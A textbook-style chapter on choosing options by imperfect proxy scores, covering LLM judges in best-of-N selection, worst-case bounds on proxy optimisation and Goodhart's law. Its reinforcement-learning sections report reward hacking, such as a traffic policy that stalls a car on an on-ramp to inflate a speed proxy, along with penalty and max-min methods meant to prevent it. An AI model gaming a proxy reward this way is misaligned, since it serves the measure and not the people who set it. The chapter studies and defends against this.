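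The textbook chapter explains why a softer goal helps so much. A search for the single best option fails whenever that option misses the shortlist, but if any of the best g options will do, the search fails only when all g miss it. The chance of that is roughly the original failure rate raised to the power g. For example, three excellent projects that each have an even chance of missing the shortlist will all miss it about one time in eight. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the three projects are excellent for the same reason and the reviewers undervalue that quality, all three may miss the shortlist.

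The chapter also suggests numbering 200 options in a spreadsheet from 1 (the best) to 200, adding a separate random number between 0 and 100 to each, and sorting by the total. The correlation between the totals and the true order is about 0.89. But the twelve options with the lowest totals will include only about five of the true best twelve on average, though almost always at least one. So a score may be excellent for drawing up a shortlist and still produce a rather inaccurate top twelve.

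A shortlist is useful only if somebody can then examine it more carefully, since the score doesn't show which of the five is the good one. A fund that can't do this has to rely on its top scorer, and may need a very large pool of candidates if ρ is low. Chin and colleagues calculated how many candidates are enough to guarantee a 90 per cent chance that the top scorer is in the best 1 per cent of the population. When ρ is 0.9, 2,188 are enough. When ρ is 0.6, the number is about 108 million, and when ρ is 0.3, it has 32 digits. These are upper limits, so somewhat smaller pools might be enough.

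Lau and Ho caution that options in the top few per cent by rank may be far from the top few per cent in value. If one project in a thousand does more good than all the others combined, choosing a different project from the top fifty is a poor result, and recovery is the better measure of success.

### Good agreement overall, weak agreement within each decision

So far every pair has come from one population. But many decisions require choosing within groups, as when a fund must finance one project in every country. A score may work well for distinguishing countries with good opportunities from those with bad ones, but poorly for comparing two projects in the same country.

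Chatbot developers have this problem with every prompt a user sends. They can generate several answers, have a second language model, the judge, score them, and send the user the highest-scoring one. People usually check such a judge by computing one correlation across answers to many prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether that correlation predicts good choices.

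The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious candidate answers, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the judge and scored every answer from 0 to 100, while stored reference scores were used as the true values. The overall correlation was 0.47, but the within-context correlation was only 0.27, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.30. Choosing by the judge's score gave a recovery of 21.0 per cent. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

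To explain the gap, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts made up 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts simply get worse answers from every model, and the judge can notice this without being able to tell which of four answers is best. The overall correlation combines both kinds of agreement:

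overall ρ = √(0.74 × 0.81) × (correlation between prompt averages) + √(0.26 × 0.19) × (within-context correlation)

Landesberg's figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompt averages. The first term is then 0.41 and the second only 0.06. If the judge could not compare answers to the same prompt at all, its overall correlation would still be 0.41, but it would choose no better than chance. Landesberg shows that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0 to 100 per cent.

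Five other judges, tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, followed the same pattern:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-context correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row of the table, recovery differs from the within-context correlation by no more than about six percentage points, which is close to what the straight-line relation predicts. The best judge in the table is far better than the one in the main test, and all five are older than the leading models of late 2026. The table is therefore better evidence about which correlation matters than about how well current models judge.

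The gap between the overall and within-context correlations depends on how much of the variation is within contexts rather than between them. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, 70 per cent of the variance in correctness was between answers to the same problem. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-context correlation was 0.30, so the overall correlation, which is the usual check, was much less misleading here.

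Adding easy comparisons makes the overall correlation more misleading. Landesberg's data included a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had written to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 per cent, though the judge was no better at choosing among the other four answers. Rescaling the scores can also raise the correlation without improving a judge's choices. A calibration that preserved the order of the scores raised the overall correlation of the five judges by about 23 per cent on average and left their recovery practically unchanged.

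One weakness of the study is that its reference scores are themselves proxies for quality, as Landesberg acknowledges. If they are noisy, the judge may track the real quality of the answers more closely than these figures suggest.

### Ties and head-to-head comparisons

The judge's weakness came partly from how it used its scale. It could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave identical scores to 66.5 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt. In 99 per cent of cases answers tied for the top score, so chance decided among them. When the judge scored two answers differently, it ordered them correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, better than the 59 per cent that the normal formula predicts for a correlation of 0.27. If ties are counted as coin tosses, its accuracy falls to 55.2 per cent.

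The harm more likely came from the judge giving most answers to the same prompt the same few scores than from the scale having only 20 levels. In a simulation by Landesberg, replacing a continuous scale with 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 per cent.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. The separate scores had tied 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. The judge now chose a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5 per cent of the time, so it could detect many differences that its scores did not show.

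This result is less general than it looks. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflated recovery. When Landesberg had judges compare all six possible pairs among four answers instead of scoring each answer separately, recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8 to 68.6 per cent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. In an analysis of incomplete pairwise records for 3,741 prompts, recovery rose instead, from 20.7 to 51.3 per cent. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8 per cent in one test and 21.0 per cent in another, so the smaller tests probably can't establish whether pairwise judging helps. It is worth trying, but its benefit for choices among four or more answers remains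 uncertain.

Asking for five scores per answer and averaging them cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99 to 29 per cent on a sample of 500, but raised accuracy only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent.

### Matching the correlation to the ranking

Anyone choosing one option within each group should measure the within-context correlation, using candidates as similar to one another as the real ones. This applies both to a fund with a separate budget for each country and to a chatbot choosing its answer. If ties are common, the fund should also calculate recovery directly, because tied scores can make the choice worse than you would expect from the correlation.

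The overall correlation is the right one to use when all the options compete in one list. A fund that can spend its whole budget anywhere benefits from knowing which countries have better projects. Similarly, a developer looking for the worst answers across all prompts, perhaps for human review, benefits from a judge that recognises difficult prompts. If the scores are jointly normal, an overall correlation of 0.47 would mean that the proxy orders 66 per cent of pairs from the pooled list correctly, and a within-context correlation of 0.27 would mean that it orders 59 per cent of pairs from the same group correctly.

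Ranking programmes or chatbots by their average scores requires those averages to correlate with average true values. When every chatbot answers the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty cancel out of the comparison, but they produced most of the 0.47 overall agreement. Landesberg's view that overall agreement is often appropriate for comparing whole systems therefore needs qualifying. A judge that is poor at individual choices can still rank two chatbots correctly over thousands of prompts if its errors don't favour either one. With only a few programmes or chatbots, a correlation between averages is too uncertain to rule out such bias, so the fund should compare scores with true values separately for each programme.

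## How much correlation guarantees an improvement

The gains calculated so far depend on the shape of the relation between score and true value, usually a straight line. If the fund knows ρ but not the shape, it can still calculate the worst average result that ρ permits. From that it can find the lowest ρ at which choosing by the score is certain to beat a random draw on average.

### The worst case for a given correlation

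Measure scores and true values in standard deviations from their means, and call the results s and v. One can always split v into two parts:

v = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) × u

Here u is what remains of v after subtracting ρs, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with s. In the straight-line case, u also averages zero at every score. Otherwise, its average may be positive at some scores and negative at others.

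Choosing projects changes how often each kind appears. Let w be a project's frequency among the chosen projects divided by its frequency in the reference distribution. If the fund keeps the top tenth, w is 10 for those projects and 0 for the rest. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the selection has moved from the reference distribution, and is the average of (w − 1)² over that distribution. It is 9 for the top tenth and 1/p − 1 for any top share p.

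Let g be the average standardised score of the chosen projects. Multiplying a quantity by w and averaging over the reference distribution gives its average among the chosen projects, so

gain in v = ρg + √(1 − ρ²) × (average of wu)

Only the average of wu is unknown. To limit it, split w as well, into 1 + gs + r, where r averages zero, has no correlation with s and has a mean square of χ² − g². The first two terms contribute nothing, because u averages zero and is uncorrelated with s. That leaves the average of ru. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger in size than the square root of the product of the two mean squares, so this average can't be lower than −√(χ² − g²). Therefore

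gain in v ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

The right-hand side is zero at the break-even correlation, where

ρ² = 1 − g²/χ²

Above that level of correlation, choosing by the score raises the average true value, whatever the shape of the relationship between score and true value. The table applies this result to normally distributed scores and the fund's usual spread of 20 welfare points.

| Projects kept | χ² | g | Break-even ρ | Worst-case gain at ρ = 0.9 | Straight-line gain at ρ = 0.9 |
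|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.798 | 0.60 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.755 | 0.81 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | 2.665 | 0.96 | −35.6 | 48.0 |

A score with ρ = 0.5 doesn't guarantee a gain even when the fund keeps the top half. It could lose 2.5 points on average there, and 24.6 if it keeps only the top tenth. The break-even correlation is 0.67 if the fund finances only the highest of ten scores, and 0.93 if it finances only the highest of a hundred.

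Stricter selection always raises the average score, but beyond some point it lowers the guaranteed gain. At ρ = 0.9, the guaranteed gain peaks at about 12.7 points, when the fund keeps roughly the top fifth.

The bound can't be improved without further information, because for every selection rule some relation between score and true value produces exactly the worst case. In the worst case for selecting the top half at ρ = 0.60, true value rises by 33 points per standard deviation of score on each side of the median but drops by 53 points at the median. The two halves then have the same average, so the fund gains nothing by choosing the top one. The earlier example of 100 options with a worthless one at the top is also an exact worst case, and its ρ of 0.94 is below the 0.985 needed to pick one option safely from those scores.

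A cliff like this has to fall exactly at the fund's cut-off, which would be an unlucky coincidence for an ordinary grant programme. It is less of a coincidence when a powerful search looks for whatever scores highest, because the search may favour options whose scores are high by mistake.

### Why a straight line helps so much

The gap between the last two columns of the table has a geometric explanation. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) treats a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two directions, so ρ = 0.5 puts the score and the true value 60 degrees apart. The correlation between the score and w is g/√χ². When we keep the top half, this correlation is 0.80 and the angle is 37 degrees.

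The gain in v is √χ² times the cosine of the angle between true value and w. If a and b are the two known angles, the third angle, c, follows the law of cosines on a sphere:

cos c = cos a × cos b + cos γ × sin a × sin b

The two arcs meet at an angle of γ. In the worst case they point in opposite directions and the angles add up. Here they add to 97 degrees, more than a right angle, so the selection lowers true value on average. In the straight-line case γ is 90 degrees, the second term disappears, and the gain is ρg, so any positive ρ helps, however strict the selection.

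The break-even rule applies to any three correlated quantities. According to R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, two known correlations determine the sign of the third only if their squares sum to more than 1. Correlations in real data are often too weak to meet this condition. Good Morning America describes a baseball example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees who batted often, players with more triples tended to have more hits, and players with more hits tended to have more home runs, but triples and home runs were not positively correlated. Triples would therefore have been a poor proxy for a manager who wanted home runs, even though both were positively correlated with hits.

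The worst case is also far from the typical one. *When is correlation transitive?* proves the same inequality, then considers quantities that point in random directions consistent with the two known correlations. On average, the third correlation then equals the product of the other two. For the fund, this gives an average gain of ρg, the same as with a straight line. But this average is a sensible forecast only for someone with no other information. The post's author agrees in a comment that a model of what causes the correlations can give a better one.

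A fund can therefore get a guarantee either by obtaining a very high ρ or by learning something about the shape of the relation between score and true value. The second is often easier, because the relation needn't be a straight line. If the average true value never falls as the score rises, keeping the highest scorers can't lower the average, even when ρ is 0.1.

The fund needs neither if it chooses by a lottery in which each project's chance is proportional to its score and all scores are positive. Then w is a linear function of the score, so r is zero and χ² equals g². The break-even correlation falls to zero, and the expected gain is exactly ρg for any shape. In the example with a worthless option at the top, this lottery has an expected value of 65.0, compared with 49.5 for a random draw and 0 for picking the top score.

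When the score is well behaved, the lottery yields a smaller gain than choosing the top scorer. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 29, so the lottery raises the average standardised score by only 0.58. Choosing the highest scorer of 100 would raise it by about 1.7.

### From projects to policies

The same bound applies to reinforcement learning, where a policy takes many actions in sequence and each one affects what happens next. To apply it, we replace the population of projects with an occupancy measure, which is the share of its time that a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is the reward averaged over its occupancy measure, just as the fund's result is the average over the projects it finances.

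Training a policy on the proxy changes its occupancy measure from that of the reference policy. The ratio w now compares the time the two policies spend in each combination, and χ² measures the distance between their occupancy measures. The improvement in average proxy reward, in standard deviations, is g. The bound limits how much training could have lowered the true reward.

In combinations that the reference policy never reaches, ρ places no limit on how low the true reward can be, and calculating w would require dividing by zero. The bound therefore covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does. In the traffic simulation, the policy trained on speed went outside this range. It made a computer-controlled car stop indefinitely on the on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do, so that highway traffic could flow quickly while the cars behind it waited.

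### A penalty for moving away

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method. They define reward hacking as the trained policy earning less true reward than the base policy, so the base policy's true reward is the baseline for the guarantee. They call a proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it falls below that baseline. They also require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under the base policy, which excludes trivial cases such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

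Their bound takes a slightly different form, because they split the proxy into a part along the true reward and a remainder:

gain in v ≥ (g − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ

This bound has the same break-even correlation as the one above but is a little looser elsewhere. For keeping the top half at ρ = 0.9, it guarantees 8.0 points instead of 9.1. Because g can never exceed √χ², the guarantee is at most 0.63 × √χ² at ρ = 0.9 and 0.27 × √χ² at ρ = 0.5, so dividing by ρ does not make weak proxies look better.

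The method maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − ρ²). A better proxy needs a smaller penalty, because √(1 − ρ²) falls from 0.87 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. Staying with the base policy yields no gain and no penalty, so the best policy under this objective can't have lower true reward than the base policy.

Ruling out harm does not guarantee a benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for every ρ below 1 there are environments in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy has a guaranteed improvement above zero. In one of their constructions, the policy has a choice in one situation but not in another, and much of the variation in the proxy is between the two situations. The policy can't shift its time in proportion to the proxy reward, as the fund's lottery does, because it doesn't control which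 situation it faces.

The usual penalty in training language models differs in what it compares and how it measures the difference. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to people's preferences. To keep the trained model close to its starting point, they penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting and trained models' action probabilities. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities, whereas χ² is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1. An answer that the trained model gives 1,000 times as often as before therefore counts as 6.9 towards the KL divergence and as 999 towards χ². The KL penalty thus penalises rare behaviour that has become common much less than χ² does, which matters most when errors have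 heavy tails.

The other difference is whether policies are compared by their action probabilities or by their occupancy. Suppose the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving a safe state at each step, and a new policy raises this to 2 per cent. The action probabilities barely change, but the chance of having left the safe state after 100 steps rises from 63 to 87 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar construction to show that no penalty from a broad family of measures on action probabilities, including KL and χ², can guarantee an improvement, however one scales it. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because an action changes what the model encounters next.

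### What the penalty achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments:

- In traffic control, the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In a simulated pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose monitoring, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, but the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin.
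- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered.
- In the chatbot test, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs at the best penalty strength.

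| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

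In traffic and glucose, the occupancy penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic it closed only 11 per cent. The usual penalty made little or no difference in glucose and the pandemic, because any setting strong enough to prevent hacking also prevented improvement. Most of the advantage came from penalising occupancy. The choice of χ² over KL mattered less, and the best result in the pandemic (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on the time spent in each state.

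In the chatbot comparison, which varies only the divergence, the main benefit of χ² was reliability. GPT-4o-mini judged the χ²-trained model's answers better than the base model's 52.8 per cent of the time in the median run, and between 52.0 and 54.0 per cent in all five runs. With the KL penalty, the median was 51.5 per cent, but one run fell to 11.9 per cent. The larger reward model is also only a proxy for human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on it because they found that the policy could hack it too.

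The experimenters chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which real users can't do, and the result is sensitive to that choice. In the traffic test, the best multiplier was 0.2, which the formula gives for ρ = 0.98. Halving it to 0.1 left the median nearly as good but made some runs fail badly. A multiplier of 0.05 led to commutes almost as bad as with no penalty.

### Training against the worst true reward

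*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, goes a step further. It treats training as a game against an adversary. The policy tries to maximise the true reward, while the adversary picks, from all the reward functions that have correlation ρ with the proxy, the one that is worst for that policy. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, and substituting it into the objective gives

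ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

which is the worst-case bound derived above. Liu and colleagues call this a max-min objective.

Subtracting g² removes the penalty for the movement strictly necessary to raise the proxy reward. However, the penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − ρ²)/ρ instead of √(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9 the two weights are similar, 0.48 and 0.44. At ρ = 0.3 they are 3.18 and 0.95, so the max-min objective gives the penalty much more weight when the proxy is weak.

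Both methods estimate w by training a network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that the original χ² method trained this network too little. In traffic, its policy spent 0.038 per cent of its time in combinations that the reference policy had never visited. Training the network for longer roughly halved that share, and the max-min policy spent no time in such combinations. Even a tiny share matters if what happens in those combinations is catastrophic.

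The experiments used the same five environments. In the table, "worst case" is the estimated value of the max-min objective, on a scale where the reference policy scores zero. The estimate leaves out combinations that the reference policy never visited.

| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: χ² penalty | True reward: max-min | Worst case: χ² penalty | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
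| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in every environment. The χ² penalty did so in four, and it led to reward hacking in the pandemic environment. But the χ² penalty earned more true reward than max-min training in three environments. This is expected, because max-min training guards against possible rewards that turned out not to be the true one.

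All the worst-case figures are negative, so none of these policies was guaranteed to be an improvement. The reference policy would have scored zero, so training did not find the best policy under its own objective. True reward did improve, but this shows that the actual rewards were more favorable than the worst case, not that the guarantee worked.

Narrowing the adversary's options did produce positive guarantees. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown, nonnegative weights. Over all such weights, the resulting policy's worst case was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. This version also earned the highest true reward of any method in the pandemic, −9.90. As with the fund, the assumption about shape helped a great deal, but only when it was right.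 When the evaluation used the features of the actual true reward, some of which were missing from training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic.

### Where the value of ρ comes from

Both methods take ρ as given, and neither can reliably estimate it without true values. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. This doesn't require the true reward, but it tends to favour high values of ρ, because a higher assumed ρ leaves the adversary fewer reward functions to choose from. The worst case for the same policy with a positive proxy gain then looks better, even though the policy is no safer.

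A wrong value can make the max-min policy worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues report all nine settings for four of the environments, and the max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of the 36 cases. In traffic, it did so only at 0.3 and 0.4. Too high a value makes the policy rely too much on the proxy. Too low a value can also do harm. At 0.1, commutes were about 40 per cent worse than under the reference policy. The theory doesn't predict this, because a low value should keep the policy close to the reference, so the likely cause is imperfect training or poor estimates of w. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known, but in the glucose test every value below 0.7 did worse than the reference policy.

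If the proxy is itself a model fitted to true values, its accuracy sets a lower bound on ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues show that when the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance in true reward, ρ is at least 1 − ε. The fund's true values have a variance of 400, so a typical error of 10 points, or a mean squared error of 100, implies a ρ of at least 0.75. That is enough to guarantee a gain from keeping the top half, but not from keeping the top tenth.

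Liu and colleagues also suggest measuring the true reward for a sample of cases, computing a confidence interval for ρ and using its lower end. With 100 cases and a sample correlation of 0.90, the standard formula gives an interval from about 0.85 to 0.93. This formula assumes roughly normal data, but the worst cases often depend on a few rare options that a sample can miss. In the example with a worthless option at the top, if the fund checked 30 of the 100 options at random, it would miss the worthless one 70 per cent of the time and calculate a ρ of exactly 1.

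Even a perfectly measured ρ describes only the reference distribution. The χ² term accounts for choosing some projects in that distribution more often than others, but not for choosing projects outside it. Adding new kinds of project to the reference distribution would help only if the fund also learned their true values and recalculated ρ.

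## Rare large errors and strong optimisation

The worst cases so far required an unlucky relation between score and true value. Scores also go wrong in a more ordinary way. Each one is the true value plus an error,

S = V + error

and when the fund keeps only the highest scores, it selects for high true values and large positive errors at the same time. Which of the two it mostly gets depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true values. ρ doesn't contain that information.

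### Where a very high score comes from

Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the independent errors have a standard deviation of 34.6, so ρ is 0.5. One project scores 200 points above average. Its true value could be average with an error of 200, or 50 points above average with an error of 150. If the errors are normal, the second explanation is about 64 times as likely as the first. A normal curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from its centre, so two fairly large deviations are much more likely than one enormous one. Very high scores therefore usually come with fairly high true values.

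The errors could instead have a heavy tail but the same standard deviation. In the example used here (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the chance of an error larger than x eventually falls as 1/x³, so an error twice as large is only about eight times as rare. The first explanation is then about 7.5 times as likely as the second, because an error of 200 is not much less likely than one of 150, while a true value 50 points above average is still rare.

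When true values are normal, one formula gives the gain for any independent error. Let m be the lowest score the fund accepts. A project with true value v passes if its error exceeds m − v, so the total gain is the average of (v − 100) times the chance of passing. For a normal distribution with variance 400, the average of (v − 100) times a smooth function of v equals 400 times the average slope of that function. The average slope of the chance of passing is the density of scores at m. Dividing by the share of projects kept gives

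gain = 400 × (density of scores at m) / (share of scores above m)

The ratio on the right is roughly the share of selected projects that clear the cut-off by less than one point. In the top 0.1 per cent, that share is about 8 per cent with normal errors and 1.5 per cent with heavy-tailed errors. As m rises, the share keeps growing for normal errors, settles at a constant for exponential errors, and falls to zero for power-law errors.

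The table gives the resulting gain over a random draw, in welfare points. ρ is 0.5 in the first three columns and 0.49 in the last, where the size of the errors depends on the true value.

| Projects kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error | Dependent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 8.0 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| Top tenth | 17.5 | 11.5 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Top 1% | 26.7 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
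| Top 0.1% | 33.7 | 11.5 | 5.9 | −94.5 |
| Top 0.01% | 39.6 | 11.5 | 2.7 | −99.0 |
| Top one in a million | 49.5 | 11.5 | 0.6 | −99.0 |

A fund that tested its score by keeping the top tenth of applicants would see nothing wrong with power-law errors. It would do slightly better than with normal errors, because a few huge errors account for much of the standard deviation, so the typical error is smaller. The gain peaks at 18.6 points when the fund keeps about the top 7 per cent, and declines as the fund becomes more selective. With 10,000 applicants and one grant, the fund would gain only about 3 points by financing the top scorer, compared with 18.6 by drawing lots among the top 700.

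### Goodhart's law in four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version from 1997 is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turned the adage into theorems about tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then distinguished four outcomes as the cut-off rises:

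| Outcome | Correlation among the selected projects | Average true value of the selected projects |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches the maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches the maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to the minimum |

Normal errors are benign because stricter selection still raises the average true value, even though the correlation between score and true value weakens. With an overall ρ of 0.5, that correlation is 0.23 within the top tenth of scores, 0.18 within the top 1 per cent and 0.11 within the top one in a million. People call this weakening "the tails come apart". The project with the highest score is rarely the best one, just as the tallest basketball player is rarely the best player. But the average true value rises from 17.5 points above the mean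 in the top tenth to 49.5 points above it in the top one in a million.

The exponential and power-law columns are both weak forms in this classification, though they look very different. Exponential errors are memoryless, so errors above 100 points exceed 100 by the same average amount as errors above 50 exceed 50. Raising the cut-off therefore changes the selected projects' errors but not their true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the same plateau appears when true values are spread evenly over a fixed range.

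Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, worked out when the gain disappears entirely. Suppose the error is independent of V and subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than having a heavy tail. If V's tail is also thinner than the error's by somewhat more than a linear factor, the average true value of the selected projects returns to the population mean as selection gets stricter. If instead the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value rises without bound, even when V has a heavy tail.

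A heavy tail in V helps the fund. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when both V and the error follow power laws, the correlation among the top scores approaches 1 if V has the thicker tail, and eventually turns negative if the error does. A fund whose best projects do thousands of times more good than its average ones can safely pick projects with extreme scores, provided its errors are not equally extreme.

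El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any case in which further selection does harm. By their definition, power-law errors can be strong, since the gain falls after its peak. But if the error is independent of true value, the fund can't do worse on average than a random draw. Thomas and Kwa's short proof is that, for any fixed error, the cut-off removes only the projects with the lowest true values, so the average true value of those that remain is at least the population average.

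### How small a share is safe to keep

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for power-law errors: don't keep a smaller share of the options than

√(ρ⁻² − 1)

Under this rule, the fraction of options kept should be at least the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. That is about half the options when the correlation ρ between proxy and true value is 0.9, and 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

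The rule comes from a model in which true values are spread evenly over a fixed range. Even with perfect scores, the true values of the top tenth of options would span only a tenth of that range. Once the differences among the selected options are about as small as the errors, the score can no longer distinguish them. Power-law errors make the ranking worse, because an error that exceeds a high threshold typically does so by an amount proportional to the threshold. A worse option needs a larger error to reach the cut-off, so if it is selected, its score tends to exceed the cut-off by more. The worst of the selected options therefore tend to have the highest scores.

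If true values have no upper limit, the rule can be far too cautious. At ρ = 0.5 it gives 1.73, which would make any selection unsafe, yet in the power-law column above the gain grows until the fund keeps only 7 per cent. In one of the paper's own examples, with power laws for both V and the error, the harm begins only when the share kept is about one in four million, although the rule would put the limit at one in 256. The formula is most useful as a warning when the options' true values are tightly bounded and their scores occasionally contain very large errors.

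When errors are normal, very large ones are too rare to crowd out true value. For this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the correlation among the selected options remains substantial as long as the share selected is above about exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the ratio in the rule. That share is 12 per cent at ρ = 0.9 and one in 50 billion at ρ = 0.99. Below it the correlation is weak, but the average true value still rises as selection gets stricter, so there is no point at which the fund should stop tightening its selection.

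### When errors depend on the true value

The last column of the table describes a fund with a few deceptive applicants. One project in a hundred is worthless, with a true value of zero. Reviewers' scores for these projects are correct on average, but have a standard deviation of 200 points. All other projects have the same normal errors as in the first column. A score of 260 is four standard deviations above the average for ordinary projects, but only 1.3 above the average for worthless ones. Roughly 0.1 per cent of all projects score higher than that, and about 97 per cent of those are worthless.

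The reviewers in this example are unbiased, in the sense that their average error is zero at every true value. The damage comes from errors being more variable for the bad projects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a more extreme case, in which the error has the same variance and a mean of zero at every true value, and differs only in its tail, which is thickest for the worst options. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

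The strong case in Majka and El-Mhamdi works in a similar way. True values are exponential with a minimum of zero, errors follow a power law, and the largest errors tend to go to the least valuable options. As the cut-off score rises, the average true value of the selected options falls towards zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which the paper presents as a reversal of earlier findings. But this comparison holds the cut-off score fixed, and far fewer options reach any given score when the tail is lighter. If we instead fix the share of options selected, the difference disappears. The top 1 per cent have an average true value of about 1 per cent of the population's, whatever the exponent.

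Even light-tailed errors can limit the gain from strong selection if they depend on V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example that is easy to apply to the fund. Suppose reviewers score projects perfectly unless the true value is within 20 points of the average. Scores in that middle band have a normal error with a standard deviation of 40 points. At very high cut-offs, nearly all the selected projects come from the band, because these errors produce very high scores more often than high true values do. The paper gives the limiting gain as zero, but it is actually 20 points, the upper edge of the band. Either way, judging exceptional projects more accurately makes extreme selection worse, because the gain would grow without limit if every project had errors that large.

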